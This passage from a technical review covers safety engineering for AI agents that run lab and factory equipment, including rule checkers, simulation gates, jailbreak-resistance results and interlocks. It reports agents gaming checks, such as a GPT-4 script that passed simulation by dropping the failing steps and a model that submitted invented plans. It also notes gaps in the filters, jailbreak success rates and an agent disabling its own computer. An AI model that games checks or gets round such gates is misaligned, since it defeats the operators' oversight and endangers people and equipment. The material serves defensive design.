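An operator can get some of the benefit of rollback by delaying the irreversible step and dividing it into smaller ones. The arm can fetch the vial, and the operator can check that the stirrer turns, before any reagent goes in. *Safe-SDL* gives an example in which an agent proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The digital twin predicts a spike to 300 °C, the software rejects the command, and the agent proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. Slow addition keeps the heat within what the cooling can remove and leaves time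 to stop. If 5 ml goes in evenly over 30 minutes and a fault appears after 6 minutes, the reactor has received only 1 ml. The example illustrates the method but does not measure its accuracy, because the command predicted to cause the spike never ran.

### Device rules at the Hein Lab

Fixed rules are the easiest way to catch errors that involve more than one device. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues built a rule checker for the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, to catch mistakes in scripts by inexperienced researchers (*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, 2024). One of these researchers had broken a dosing machine's glass door by forgetting the command to open it, and an AI agent writing such scripts could omit the same command.

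RABIT sorts equipment into four types: containers, robot arms, dosing systems, and action devices such as heaters and centrifuges. It tracks a few facts about each, such as whether a door is open or a gripper is holding something. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which should hold afterwards. RABIT has 11 general rules, such as keeping the arm out of a device whose door is closed, and four that apply only to the Hein Lab, such as adding solid to a container before liquid. It checks each command just before the device receives it and halts the experiment if a precondition fails. After the command runs, it compares the devices' reported state with the expected state.

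A collaborator tested the tool by acting as a naive programmer and making 16 unsafe changes to scripts. Most of the work used a testbed of cheap educational robot arms and cardboard copies of the real devices.

| Version of RABIT | Unsafe changes caught |
|---|---|
| As first written | 8 of 16 |
| After revisions that followed the first misses | 12 of 16 |
| With a simulator of the arm's path added | 13 of 16 |

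The first version of RABIT missed collisions between two arms, which the researchers then prevented by letting only one arm move at a time or by giving each its own space. It also ignored the length of a vial in the gripper, so a vial hit the platform before any alarm. RABIT never detected that an arm had failed to pick up its vial, because the gripper couldn't sense whether it was holding anything. The version that caught 12 changes caught all six that could have broken expensive equipment, but only one of the three that would have wasted chemicals. RABIT raised no false alarms.

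A new laboratory should expect a detection rate below the final 81%, because Wattoo and colleagues used the same 16 changes to revise the tool and then to test it. They warn against reading the figure as a detection rate for everyday use. Even if the 16 changes were an unbiased sample, detecting 13 of them would be compatible with a true rate between about 54% and 96%, at 95% confidence.

The rules alone added about 0.03 seconds to each command. The simulator added about 2 seconds, mostly because of its graphical display. To set up the tool, a Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment, and the developers then spent about four hours correcting the entries. One error was a minus sign in a location, which would have made RABIT protect the wrong region.

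### What AutoLabs' self-checks fixed and introduced

Rules catch only errors that somebody anticipated, so some developers also have a language model review the plan. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States that turns a chemist's request into instructions for Big Kahuna, a commercial robotic workstation. A supervisor model hands the work to five specialised agents, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, arrange vials, add steps such as heating, and write the final procedure.

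The final procedure then goes through one of two kinds of self-check. In a guided check, the software prompts the model to check for known types of mistake one at a time, such as choosing the wrong rack of vials or putting two chemicals into one step. In an unguided check, the model receives its original instructions, the conversation and the procedure, and looks for any error. It may revise the procedure up to five times. Ordinary code then converts the procedure into the robot's instruction file, since the conversion follows fixed rules and doesn't need a model.

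The researchers compared 20 configurations of the system, with and without its various agents and checks, and ran each ten times. The five experiments ranged from eight calibration samples to a timed study of 24 reaction mixtures on several plates. R&D World reports that the robot fully executed two of the five. Most of the evidence therefore comes from comparing written procedures with correct ones the researchers had prepared by hand.

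The journal version of *AutoLabs* concludes that guided checks were best at correcting the steps, while unguided checks by a reasoning model were best at correcting amounts. The timed study shows why amounts need their own check. Each 2 ml mixture needs an acid catalyst concentration of 0.025 M (moles per litre) from a 0.5 M stock, so the right volume is 0.025 × 2 / 0.5, or 0.1 ml. If a procedure called for 1 ml, its format would be valid and the robot could dispense that volume, but the mixture would contain ten times the intended amount of acid.

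Unguided checks could also introduce faults, such as redundant steps for adding water. If a model edits a procedure after it has passed the range and rule checks, the edited version may no longer pass them, so the software should run them again.

The choice of model mattered more than any check. Replacing OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3-mini, which works through problems step by step, cut errors in chemical amounts by more than 85% on complex tasks. Both models are now old. The better configurations scored above 0.89 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and unnecessary steps. A procedure with a high F1 score can still be unsafe to run. If it should have 50 steps and omits only the one to cap the vials, it scores 0.99.

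Human reviewers had the opposite weakness from the automated checks. An expert engineer improved the results considerably but overlooked missing stirring speeds, caps assigned to the wrong plate and an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. R&D World reports that the procedures were less accurate when non-experts answered the system's questions than when the system used its own judgement, so asking about a missing detail helps only if the person knows the answer.

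Li and colleagues describe AEGIS, which checks liquid-handling protocols with both a database of rules and a language model. On 24 protocols, the combination reached an adjusted F1 of up to 0.968, compared with 0.741 for the rules alone and 0.789 to 0.909 for language models alone.

### A simulation gate for trapped ions

A gate is useful only if the agent cannot go around it. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate built for an experiment at Duke University that holds charged atoms in electric fields and controls them with lasers. ARTIQ is the software that times the lasers and voltages to the nanosecond. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote its own ARTIQ programs but had no direct connection to the equipment.

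Every call from the agent goes to a filter, which forwards it only if it has an authorisation token. Each token covers the exact contents of one call, so changing a single number in a script invalidates the token. To get a token automatically, a script must first pass a search for forbidden programming constructs. The filter then runs the script on a simulator that lists every operation the hardware would perform, such as setting a voltage or a frequency. If any operation exceeds the limit for its device, the filter blocks the script. If the simulator cannot reach a clear result, a person has to decide.

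Some actions, mainly those that could damage hardware irreversibly, always need a token from a person. The operators also gave the agent no access to two hazardous devices. The filter rejects any script that uses the oxygen valve, and the oven that supplies the atoms is not connected to the agent's software.

QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary from the University of Maryland, notes that this arrangement let the agent develop new experiments instead of choosing from ready-made routines. At Duke, the agent built a working set of calibrations with some advice from the operators. At Maryland, the researchers ran the filter on a second machine, without trapped ions, and tested it with 1,932 scripts. The filter falsely rejected none of the 631 realistic calibration scripts in a control set. If those scripts were a random sample, the true rate of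 false rejections would be below about 0.5% at 95% confidence. However, calibration scripts resemble one another, and the rate could be higher for a new type of experiment.

QLab also says that the filter blocked every unsafe or disallowed request, but this is true only of requests that the filter's rules cover. Wang and colleagues found other scripts that passed, some because protection against them depended on the operator's settings and others because of gaps that remain open. They designed the filter to catch an agent's honest mistakes, and say that resisting a determined attacker would need further layers of protection.

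The filter can miss problems even when the agent is honest. It checks whether a script stays within hardware limits, so a meaningless experiment can pass. Several beams that are each within their limits can also pass when their combined power is too high, unless the operator has set a limit for the total. The paper's description of the design says that the filter blocks devices missing from the operator's settings and refers them to a person, but its list of limitations says that they pass. Anyone who installs the filter should test this with a harmless device.

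Scripts that react to measurements are harder to simulate. The simulator always returns the same reading, a photon count of zero, so it follows only one branch of any decision that depends on the count. A script with ten yes-or-no measurements can have up to 1,024 paths. The automatic guarantee therefore covers only scripts whose hardware operations do not depend on measurements during the run. On the illustrative bench, the guarantee would not cover a script that adds more reagent whenever the yield looks low.

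### How well a simulated pass predicts a real one

The trapped-ion simulator only has to list commands, but a simulator that predicts motion or heat also has to get the physics right. *Safe-SDL* recommends quick, simplified models for routine work and detailed physical models for high-risk operations, such as reactions that could run away. After each run, the software should compare the prediction with the measurements and restrict operations if the two keep diverging.

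Few studies have measured how often a plan that passes in simulation also works on real equipment. Li and colleagues cite two that tested programs written by coding agents. In one, 8 of the 10 tasks that programs solved in a reconstructed scene also succeeded on the real robot. In the other, called ReSkill, programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. Both studies counted completed tasks, and a program can complete a task after knocking something over, so neither shows how often the programs ran safely.

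The survey also describes a much worse result from robotic endoscopy. Replaying recorded data appeared to support one combination of controllers, but all 16 physical insertion attempts with it ended in an emergency stop. Simulators are more dependable for checking geometry and counts, such as whether a row of tips fits into a trough, which VERID's simulator predicted correctly in the dye trial.

An agent's plan may also pass simulation without doing the job. In an early study of a liquid-handling robot, GPT-4 had up to five rounds to correct its script using the simulator's error messages. In 12 of 17 sessions, it produced a script for changing a cell culture's medium that the simulator accepted. For a longer protocol, one script ran without errors only because it left out the operations that had caused them. A simulation gate should therefore also check that the plan still contains every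 operation the scientist requested.

### RoboGuard and requirements written in logic

A fixed limit cannot easily express a requirement such as "do not block the exit while people are in the room", which depends on what is happening around the robot. RoboGuard, one of the systems that Li and colleagues review, writes such requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen always, eventually or in a certain order. On the illustrative bench, one requirement would be

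G(door open → arm still)

where G means "at every moment" and the arrow means "implies".

RoboGuard uses a language model, assumed to be trustworthy, to turn general safety rules into logical requirements for the robot's current surroundings. It then builds a controller that follows the proposed plan as far as those requirements allow. In tests with the most effective jailbreaks (instructions designed to make a model ignore its safety training), RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from over 92% to below 3%.

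A later benchmark, RoboJailBench, found weaker protection from RoboGuard. RoboGuard reduced the success rate of an automated attack called RoboPAIR from 81% to 31%, but attacks that disguise the harmful idea still succeeded 94% of the time. The tests used different models and attacks, so the results do not contradict each other. An operator should not expect the 3% to hold against attacks that RoboGuard's developers did not try.

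Formal checking cannot correct a badly written requirement. On the Planetarium benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Software could solve 94.4% of the translations, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. Newer models may translate better, but a valid specification can easily describe the wrong problem. For example, if the model leaves the guard door out of the requirement, a controller can satisfy the requirement and still move the arm while the door is open.

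Formal requirements are particularly useful for detecting impossible requests. In a trial with a four-legged robot, a system that translated navigation commands into temporal logic handled 52 commands correctly, including 12 that no route could satisfy, on which it stopped. Another system, which wrote ordinary Python programs, gave acceptable results for 23 of the 52 and did not explicitly identify the impossible ones, although it handled rephrased commands better.

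### Programs for factory controllers

Factories have used some of these methods longer than laboratories have, because an error in a programmable logic controller can stop a production line. Many times a second, the controller reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. Engineers check new code with compilers and model checkers before loading it.

A compiler translates the program into instructions for the controller and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. It would reject a misspelt variable but accept a program that starts the heater while the stirrer is off. A model checker looks for that kind of error. It takes a model of the program and a requirement, such as "the heater is never on while the stirrer is off", and checks every state the model can reach. If a state violates the requirement, the checker returns the sequence of inputs that led to it, which shows the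 programmer what to fix.

Exploring every possible state soon takes a lot of computation. Twenty on-off signals have about a million combinations, and forty have about a trillion. *Safe-SDL* therefore recommends putting the most critical safety logic into a component small enough for a model checker to cover, and testing the rest conventionally.

LLM4PLC (2024) put a language model in a loop with a grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker. The language model writes a program, the tools report errors, and the language model tries again. Li and colleagues report that this loop, together with extra training of the language model, raised the rate of successful generation from 47% to 72%. In an earlier study, researchers gave 100 control tasks to GPT-4 but compiled only some of its answers.

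Newer work has shown how much these checks can miss. SemaPLC (2026) accepts a program only after tests that include running it on live controller software not connected to a factory. On its 65 project tasks, the methods being compared scored within 10 points of one another when the researchers inspected the code's structure. When they ran the programs and compared their behaviour with that of correct ones, SemaPLC scored 52.2 and the others scored between 22.4 and 31.4.

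PLCWorld (2026) connects each program to a simulated plant and counts safety violations separately from success. A frontier model succeeded in about 83% of the easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones.

A proof can also cover the wrong property. A 2026 benchmark includes sabotaged controller programs that never finish their cycle. They would have passed a check against an obvious valve-safety requirement, because a program stuck in a loop never gives the forbidden command. The operator also needs to require that the cycle always finishes and, usually, that the machine eventually does its job.

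Something outside the model should approve the plan. In one study of commissioning (bringing new equipment into service), a small language model received 22 tasks that had no valid answer. It submitted invented plans for 21 of them, and a separate acceptance program rejected all 21.

### Turning an explored procedure into a fixed script

When an agent improvises, every new plan has to pass all of these checks again. An agent can instead explore a task under supervision until it finds a method that works, write the method as a fixed script, and run only the script from then on. A person can read the script once, and the same version can go through simulation and supervised trials. In Anthropic's tests, Claude arrived at its laser-alignment script through this kind of exploration.

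QuEra Computing, which builds quantum computers from neutral atoms, reported a similar use. Its lasers must stay locked to a very precise frequency to interact with the atoms. According to Anthropic, an agent developed a controller that recovers a lost lock 99.3% of the time without human help. If the lock were lost ten times a day, for example, staff would have to step in about once every two weeks.

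The 99.3% figure comes from the companies involved, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts. It could mean 149 successes out of 150 or 14,895 out of 15,000, and the second would be much stronger evidence. Failures in this task also do little harm, provided that a failed recovery only leaves the laser unlocked until somebody fixes it. Seven failures in a thousand would be too many for a step that handles an irreplaceable sample.

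A fixed script can still behave differently from one run to the next. An alignment script has to respond to what the camera shows, so a reviewer cannot know every movement in advance, and a simulator that returns one constant image would test only one path. But if the script is limited to, for example, 20 adjustments of at most a tenth of a degree each, after which it stops and requests help, a reviewer can work out that the laser could move two degrees at most.

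An approval should apply to one exact version of a script and the conditions under which it was checked. The trapped-ion filter stores a digital fingerprint of each script that passes and skips the simulation if an identical script arrives later. The fingerprint does not change when the limits do, so a script that passed under an old limit can still run after the operator tightens that limit, unless the operator cancels the stored approval by hand. Recording the versions of the limits, drivers and device descriptions with the fingerprint would let software cancel outdated approvals automatically.

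The script should also begin by checking the state of the equipment. A pipetting script that has worked a hundred times will still dispense onto the bare deck if nobody has loaded a plate. An agent reasoning at each step might have noticed that the plate was missing. Preconditions like RABIT's at the start of the script can restore part of that protection if a sensor can detect whether the plate is there.

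## Enforcing limits while the equipment runs

A script can confirm that a plate is in place before it starts, but ten minutes later a technician may open the guard door, or the reaction may give off more heat than expected. The agent cannot be relied on to keep the equipment within its limits during the run. It may keep requesting more heat because the thermometer has slipped out of the liquid. It may also respond too slowly, since an arm moving at 1 metre per second can cross the bench before a language model has answered. Or the connection may drop and leave the heater at its last setting.

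Safeguards therefore need their own sensors and must act without waiting for the agent. Wang and colleagues' trapped-ion filter also protects the equipment without relying on the agent's cooperation.

### Interlocks, watchdogs and emergency stops

The simplest interlocks are electrical. On the illustrative bench, opening the guard door opens a switch that cuts power to the arm's motors, and no message from the agent can close the switch. Safeguards that need more logic can run on a safety controller, a small computer built to detect its own faults. The agent's computer may read the safety controller's status but should not be able to change the controller's program or limits.

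Ordinary software can also block commands if it sits between the agent and the hardware. *APEXA* (2026) describes an agent for a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays for studying materials. The server that controls the motors runs five safety checks before any command reaches the motors, so the same code applies whichever model sent the command. The researchers tested the checks with four models from three companies, but only on simulated motors. Such checks are stronger than a prompt instruction but weaker than the door switch, because they fail if the server crashes or the agent finds another route to the motors.

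The checks also have to cover the relevant dangers. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra chose every movement of a simulated two-armed robot. Software rejected invalid targets and planned a path to each valid one, but the researchers warn that this did not guarantee a collision-free path. In one task, the robot knocked over a tower of blocks while reaching for the next block.

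A watchdog timer protects against control software that stops responding. The software must signal the timer at set intervals, and if a signal does not arrive, the timer puts the equipment into a preset state. Suppose the liquid in the reactor is at 75 °C and warming by 0.39 °C per second when the software freezes. It will reach 80 °C in about 13 seconds. A watchdog that waits 30 seconds would act too late, but one that waits 5 seconds would act at about 77 °C.

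The watchdog's signal should come from the software that controls the heater, not from the language model, which may legitimately take a minute to answer. The signal should stop when that software malfunctions. If a separate background process keeps signalling after the control loop has frozen, the watchdog will never act. A watchdog also does not protect against a wrong command that arrives on time, or an old command that stays in force after the agent has disconnected. Commands can include an expiry time to prevent the second problem. For example, "Hold 60 °C for 30 minutes, then stop heating" leaves the reactor in a known condition even if no further command arrives.

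An emergency stop lets a person halt the equipment when the automatic safeguards have missed something, so it doesn't help when a bench runs unattended at night. It has to stop every machine that could cause harm. If the button is wired only to a robot arm, for example, a pump would keep adding reagent. Releasing the button should not restart anything until someone has inspected the bench. On the flow-chemistry platform that Möller and colleagues describe, only a technician at the robot's own computer, identified by name and PIN, can resolve a paused run. The platform also starts in simulation mode, and someone has to change its configuration before it will run real hardware.

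### Isolating the agent's computer

A coding agent can disable the computer it runs on, as one did in the run that Li and colleagues report. If that computer also held the watchdog, the limits and the log, the operator would lose all three at once. The watchdog, limits and log belong on a separate machine, which the agent can reach only through a gateway that accepts a fixed set of requests. The agent's own machine can limit how much memory the agent uses and how many processes it starts, and deny it administrator rights.

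*RHO* (2026), a system in which coding agents rewrite robot programs, similarly separates the agent, the simulated robots and the evaluator. The agent can reach the robots only through an approved interface. The stated purpose is to stop agents from looking up the benchmark's answers, but the separation also makes it harder for an agent to damage the evaluator by accident.

Isolation protects the computer, but a program can still command a dangerous movement without exceeding its software permissions. Li and colleagues therefore argue for enforcing limits where commands reach the equipment. They cite 110 simulated trials designed to make a drone leave its permitted zone. The language model declined 48 of the commands, the server blocked the other 62, and no drone left the zone.

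A gate that relies on another model gives less certainty. LEASH, a system in the same review, uses a separate model to judge the task, each proposed action, and each gripper opening or pour. On 92 simulated tasks, it reduced the harm rate from 11.23% to zero when GPT-6 Astra was planning. With GPT-6 Luna, another model in the same family, the rate fell from 61.23% to 12.68%.

### How often a safeguard may fail

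Safeguards can also fail, and functional safety is the engineering discipline that makes protective functions reliable to a stated level. The robot standard uses performance levels from a to e, which ISO 13849-1 defines. Each level corresponds to a range for the rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave a function unable to act when needed. IEC 62061 has a parallel scheme of safety integrity levels (SILs), and Part 2 of the robot standard (ISO, 2025) refers to both schemes. The last column of the table below assumes continuous operation at the highest failure rate in each range.

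| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Comparable SIL | Average time to a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | 1 year |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 1,140 years |

Each level applies to a complete function, from the sensor to the part that cuts the power. Suppose the door switch, the safety controller and the motor relay each have 4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Each part alone meets level d, but the function needs all three, so the rates add up to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is only level c. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) aims for components capable of level e but does not claim that level for the complete robot.

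The structure of a safeguard matters as well as its failure rate. The previous robot standard required level d with a "category 3" structure, in which no single fault may disable the function. Designers usually achieve this with two separate channels. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by a maker of robot controls, explains that the new edition no longer requires category 3 if the failure rate is low enough. A second channel may still be worth adding on an unusual laboratory bench, because it gives some protection if the estimated failure rate is too optimistic.

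A safeguard's benefit also depends on how often the agent needs it. The illustrative agent sends one dangerous heating command every 50 days on average. If the thermal cut-out has 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and nobody tests it, the first dangerous command after a failure overheats the reactor. The reactor therefore overheats about as often as the cut-out fails, or once in 114 years. If a technician tests the cut-out every two weeks and repairs any fault, only about one failure in eight will be followed by a dangerous command before the next test. The average time between overheatings then rises to about 900 years. If the agent sent a dangerous command every day, the same tests would barely lengthen that time.

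A language model has no comparable hourly failure rate, because its errors depend on its input rather than on how long it has been running. A high performance level does not show that the limit is right. A level e cut-out set to 180 °C by mistake will let the reactor overheat even if the cut-out works as designed.

### Deriving a control barrier function

A thermal cut-out shuts off all the heat at once, which may ruin the sample. A control barrier function acts earlier and reduces the heat only as much as necessary.

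Let *h* be the margin that remains before a limit. It is positive inside the limit and zero at the limit. For the reactor, *h* = 80 − *T*, where *T* is the liquid's temperature in °C. The margin may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. A common form of the condition, which *Safe-SDL* also uses, is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a positive constant that the designer chooses. If the margin shrinks as fast as this allows, then *h*(*t*) = *h*(0)e^(−*γt*), which gets closer and closer to zero but never reaches it. If the margin shrinks more slowly, it is always at least that large. A system that starts within the limit therefore stays within it.

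Turning this into a rule for the agent's commands requires a model of the equipment, d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*. Here *x* is the state, *u* is the command, *f* describes what happens without a command and *g* describes the command's effect. By the chain rule, d*h*/d*t* = *h*′(*x*)[*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*], so the condition becomes

*h*′(*x*)*f*(*x*) + *h*′(*x*)*g*(*x*)*u* + *γh*(*x*) ≥ 0

With several state variables, the gradient of *h* replaces *h*′. The only unknown is *u*, so software can calculate which commands are allowed at each moment.

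Take this illustrative model of the reactor, with time in seconds:

d*T*/d*t* = −0.002(*T* − 20) + 0.5*u*

The first term is heat lost to a room at 20 °C. The heater's power *u* runs from 0 to 1, and full power adds 0.5 °C per second. Because *h* falls by one degree for every degree that *T* rises, *h*′ = −1. With *γ* = 0.02 per second, the condition is

0.002(*T* − 20) − 0.5*u* + 0.02(80 − *T*) ≥ 0

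which gives

*u* ≤ [0.002(*T* − 20) + 0.02(80 − *T*)] / 0.5

At 75 °C, the highest power allowed is (0.11 + 0.10) / 0.5, or 0.42. At 80 °C it is 0.12 / 0.5, or 0.24, which is exactly enough to replace the heat lost to the room.

*Safe-SDL* applies the condition through a filter that changes the agent's command as little as possible. If the agent requests *u*_agent, the filter sends

*u*\* = the allowed *u* that minimises (*u* − *u*_agent)²

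With a single heater, the filter applies the smaller of the requested power and the maximum allowed. At 75 °C, a request for 0.3 goes through unchanged and a request for full power is cut to 0.42. With several devices and limits, the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem each time, and it needs a fallback for when no command satisfies every limit.

The choice of *γ* determines how early the filter intervenes. The maximum power for three values is as follows.

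| Temperature | *γ* = 0.005 | *γ* = 0.02 | *γ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 °C | 0.36 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 75 °C | 0.27 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 80 °C | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The lowest value slows the heating from the start. The highest value allows full power until about 76 °C and then cuts it sharply, which leaves little margin for a late reading or a heater that is slow to respond.

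Sensor error and delay both weaken the guarantee. The bench's thermometer can be wrong by 2 °C, so the filter should use 78 °C as its limit instead of 80 °C. This lowers the maximum setting at a reading of 75 °C from 0.42 to 0.34. The filter must also recalculate often enough. If it recalculated only once a minute, with the limit at 80 °C, a setting of 0.42 at 75 °C would heat the liquid to about 80.7 °C. *Safe-SDL* recommends running these filters on dedicated hardware, independent of the higher-level software, so that a busy planning computer cannot delay them.

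### When the reaction produces its own heat

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the equipment model. Suppose the model leaves out heat from the reaction, which adds 0.2 °C per second. At 80 °C, the temperature then rises by 0.08 °C per second (−0.12 + 0.2) even with the heater off, so no heater setting can prevent the rise.

The filter makes things slightly worse at first, because it still allows a heater power of 0.24 at 80 °C. By about 87 °C it has turned the heater off, but the temperature still rises towards 120 °C, where the heat lost to the room would balance the heat from the reaction. Most reactions speed up as they get hotter, so a real mixture might never reach a balance.

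Adding the reaction heat to the model helps only a little. The filter would then turn the heater off at about 75.6 °C, but 53 seconds later the liquid would still pass 80 °C. *Safe-SDL* notes that control barrier functions work only if the commands have enough influence over the quantity being protected. Here they do not, because turning off the heater does not remove heat from the liquid.

The reactor therefore needs independent cooling, with its own temperature probe and a valve that the agent cannot close. The cooling has to remove at least 0.08 °C per second at 80 °C to hold the temperature steady. If it can remove 0.3 °C per second, the liquid cools by 0.22 °C per second. Adding the reagent slowly, as in the earlier catalyst example, also helps. At 80 °C, the vessel loses 0.12 °C per second to the room, so with the heater off, a feed that never produces more heat than that cannot push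 the liquid past its limit. But the pump has to stop early enough, because reagent already in the vessel keeps reacting.

### Keeping a robot clear of people

For a robot arm near people, the margin to protect is a distance. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops in time to avoid reaching anyone who approaches. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the formulas for this distance, which used to be in a separate specification, are now in a mandatory annex to Part 2 of the robot standard. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) writes out the formula from the earlier specification as

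*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ

*S*ₕ is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped, *S*ᵣ is how far the robot moves before it reacts, and *S*ₛ is how far it moves while braking. *C* allows for a hand or arm that reaches past the sensor before the sensor detects it. The two *Z* terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives values for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that moves at 1.0 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2.0 metres per second squared. The robot takes 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5 seconds to brake.

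| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) | 1.12 |
| The robot moves before it reacts | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 |
| The robot moves while braking | 1.0² / (2 × 2.0) | 0.25 |
| Allowance for reach and measurement errors | *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*ᵣ | 0.33 |
| Total | | 1.90 |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's own movement, so it depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumes only 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small, and calculates a distance of 0.35 metres for a slower robot. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the same robot would need about 0.53 metres. Wear, a heavier load or a dirty sensor can also increase the required distance by lengthening the robot's reaction or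 braking time. In one example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a measured distance of 2.0 metres is about 0.86 metres too short for that day's conditions.

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) instead solves the formula for the highest speed at which the robot may approach a person at a given distance. The second column below applies that result to the same robot and person. The third column shows a simpler rule, in which a laser scanner monitors an outer and an inner field. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot runs at full speed while the outer field is clear, reduces its speed linearly as the person comes closer, and stops when the person enters the inner field.

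| Distance to the person | Highest speed by the formula | Speed with two fields at 0.65 and 1.90 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1.90 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 1.50 m | 0.72 m/s | 0.68 m/s |
| 1.00 m | 0.32 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| 0.65 m | 0 | 0 |

With these fields, the simpler rule always keeps the robot within the formula's limit and reduces its speed only slightly. If the inner boundary were at 0.4 metres, the robot would still be moving at 0.17 metres per second when the person was 0.65 metres away.

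A control barrier function can also enforce the distance, but its margin should account for how much closer the person and the robot may come while the robot brakes. In the worked example in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the gap shrinks from 1.90 to 0.33 metres before the robot stops. The paper's function therefore predicts the smallest distance during the whole stop and keeps it from falling below the limit.

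Some applications allow contact and limit its force. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* gives the corresponding speed limit as

*v*_max = (*F*_max / √*k*) × √(1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ)

where *F*_max is the permitted force, *k* is the stiffness of the contact, and *m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ are the moving masses of the robot and the body part. With illustrative values of 100 newtons, 40,000 newtons per metre, 5 kg for the arm and 1.25 kg for a hand and forearm, the limit is 0.5 metres per second. This describes a brief collision with a part of the body that is free to move away. An arm that traps a hand against the bench can keep pressing, so clamping needs a separate limit. Neither limit is much use if the gripper is holding a needle or broken glass, which concentrates the same force on a tiny area.

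Vision-language models may help robots share a laboratory with people, but they are too unreliable to keep those people safe. In *Human-Aware Robot Behaviour in Self-Driving Labs*, Veeramani, Kisil and colleagues (2026) worked with mobile robots that wait whenever a laser sensor detects a person in the way. They trained a model to judge from images whether the person was blocking the robot, using the equipment or both, so that the robot could ask a sensible question instead of waiting. The trained versions were wrong in 6 to 30% of test cases, even though the people in the images were the researchers. In one scenario, adding measured distances to the prompt reduced accuracy from 88% to 70%. Some of these errors would only make the robot wait unnecessarily. The model could reasonably be used to choose what the robot asks, as long as the laser sensor still controls whether the robot may move.

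### Choosing a safe state

An arm that brakes hard to prevent a collision may create another hazard, such as acid splashing out of an open vial. A distance of 1.90 metres protects a technician from the arm, but not necessarily from the acid. Part 2 of the ISO standard covers laboratory automation but excludes hazards from loads such as acids.

A safe state is the condition equipment should be in after a fault, and it can include leaving the power on. To choose one, the operator has to work out what heat, material or weight will remain when the power goes off, and what could keep it under control. The choices for the illustrative bench might be as follows.

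| Equipment | What a plain power cut does | Safer choice | When the safer choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor with a heat-producing reaction | The stirrer and cooling stop while the reaction continues | Heater and feed off, stirrer and cooling on, vent open | The stirrer has already been off for a while, and unmixed reagents could react all at once when it restarts |
| Glass vessel in a gripper | A gripper that needs power to hold on drops the vessel | The gripper keeps its hold with limited force while the arm stays still | The gripper has closed on someone's finger |
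| Moving arm | The brakes lock abruptly and the load may spill | The arm slows along its planned path, and then the power goes off | The arm has pinned someone, or has stopped above a vessel that is venting hot vapour |

The reactor's safe state has to hold during a power cut. When the electricity fails, springs can open the cooling valve and close the feed valve, but the stirrer needs a battery. If the battery lasts 20 minutes and the reaction needs an hour to finish, the state is safe for only 20 minutes. In that case, the operator needs a larger battery, a smaller batch or someone who can arrive before the battery runs out.

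A gripper with a spring or a self-locking screw can hold the glass vessel without power. The gripper also needs a manual release, so a technician can free a trapped finger without waiting for the software to restart. Lowering the vessel onto a tray may be better than holding it for hours, but only if the arm's sensors still work and the path is clear.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts it immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under control and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop brakes it the same way but leaves the power on. Category 1 often suits an arm that carries liquid, but gentler braking requires a larger separation distance. In the earlier example, halving the braking rate to avoid spills increases that distance from 1.90 to 2.95 metres. Putting a lid on the vial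 or slowing the arm may be more practical.

Some machines cannot safely stop at once. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* explains that a walking robot's stopping time depends on how it is balancing and where it is in its stride. Cutting its power may make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

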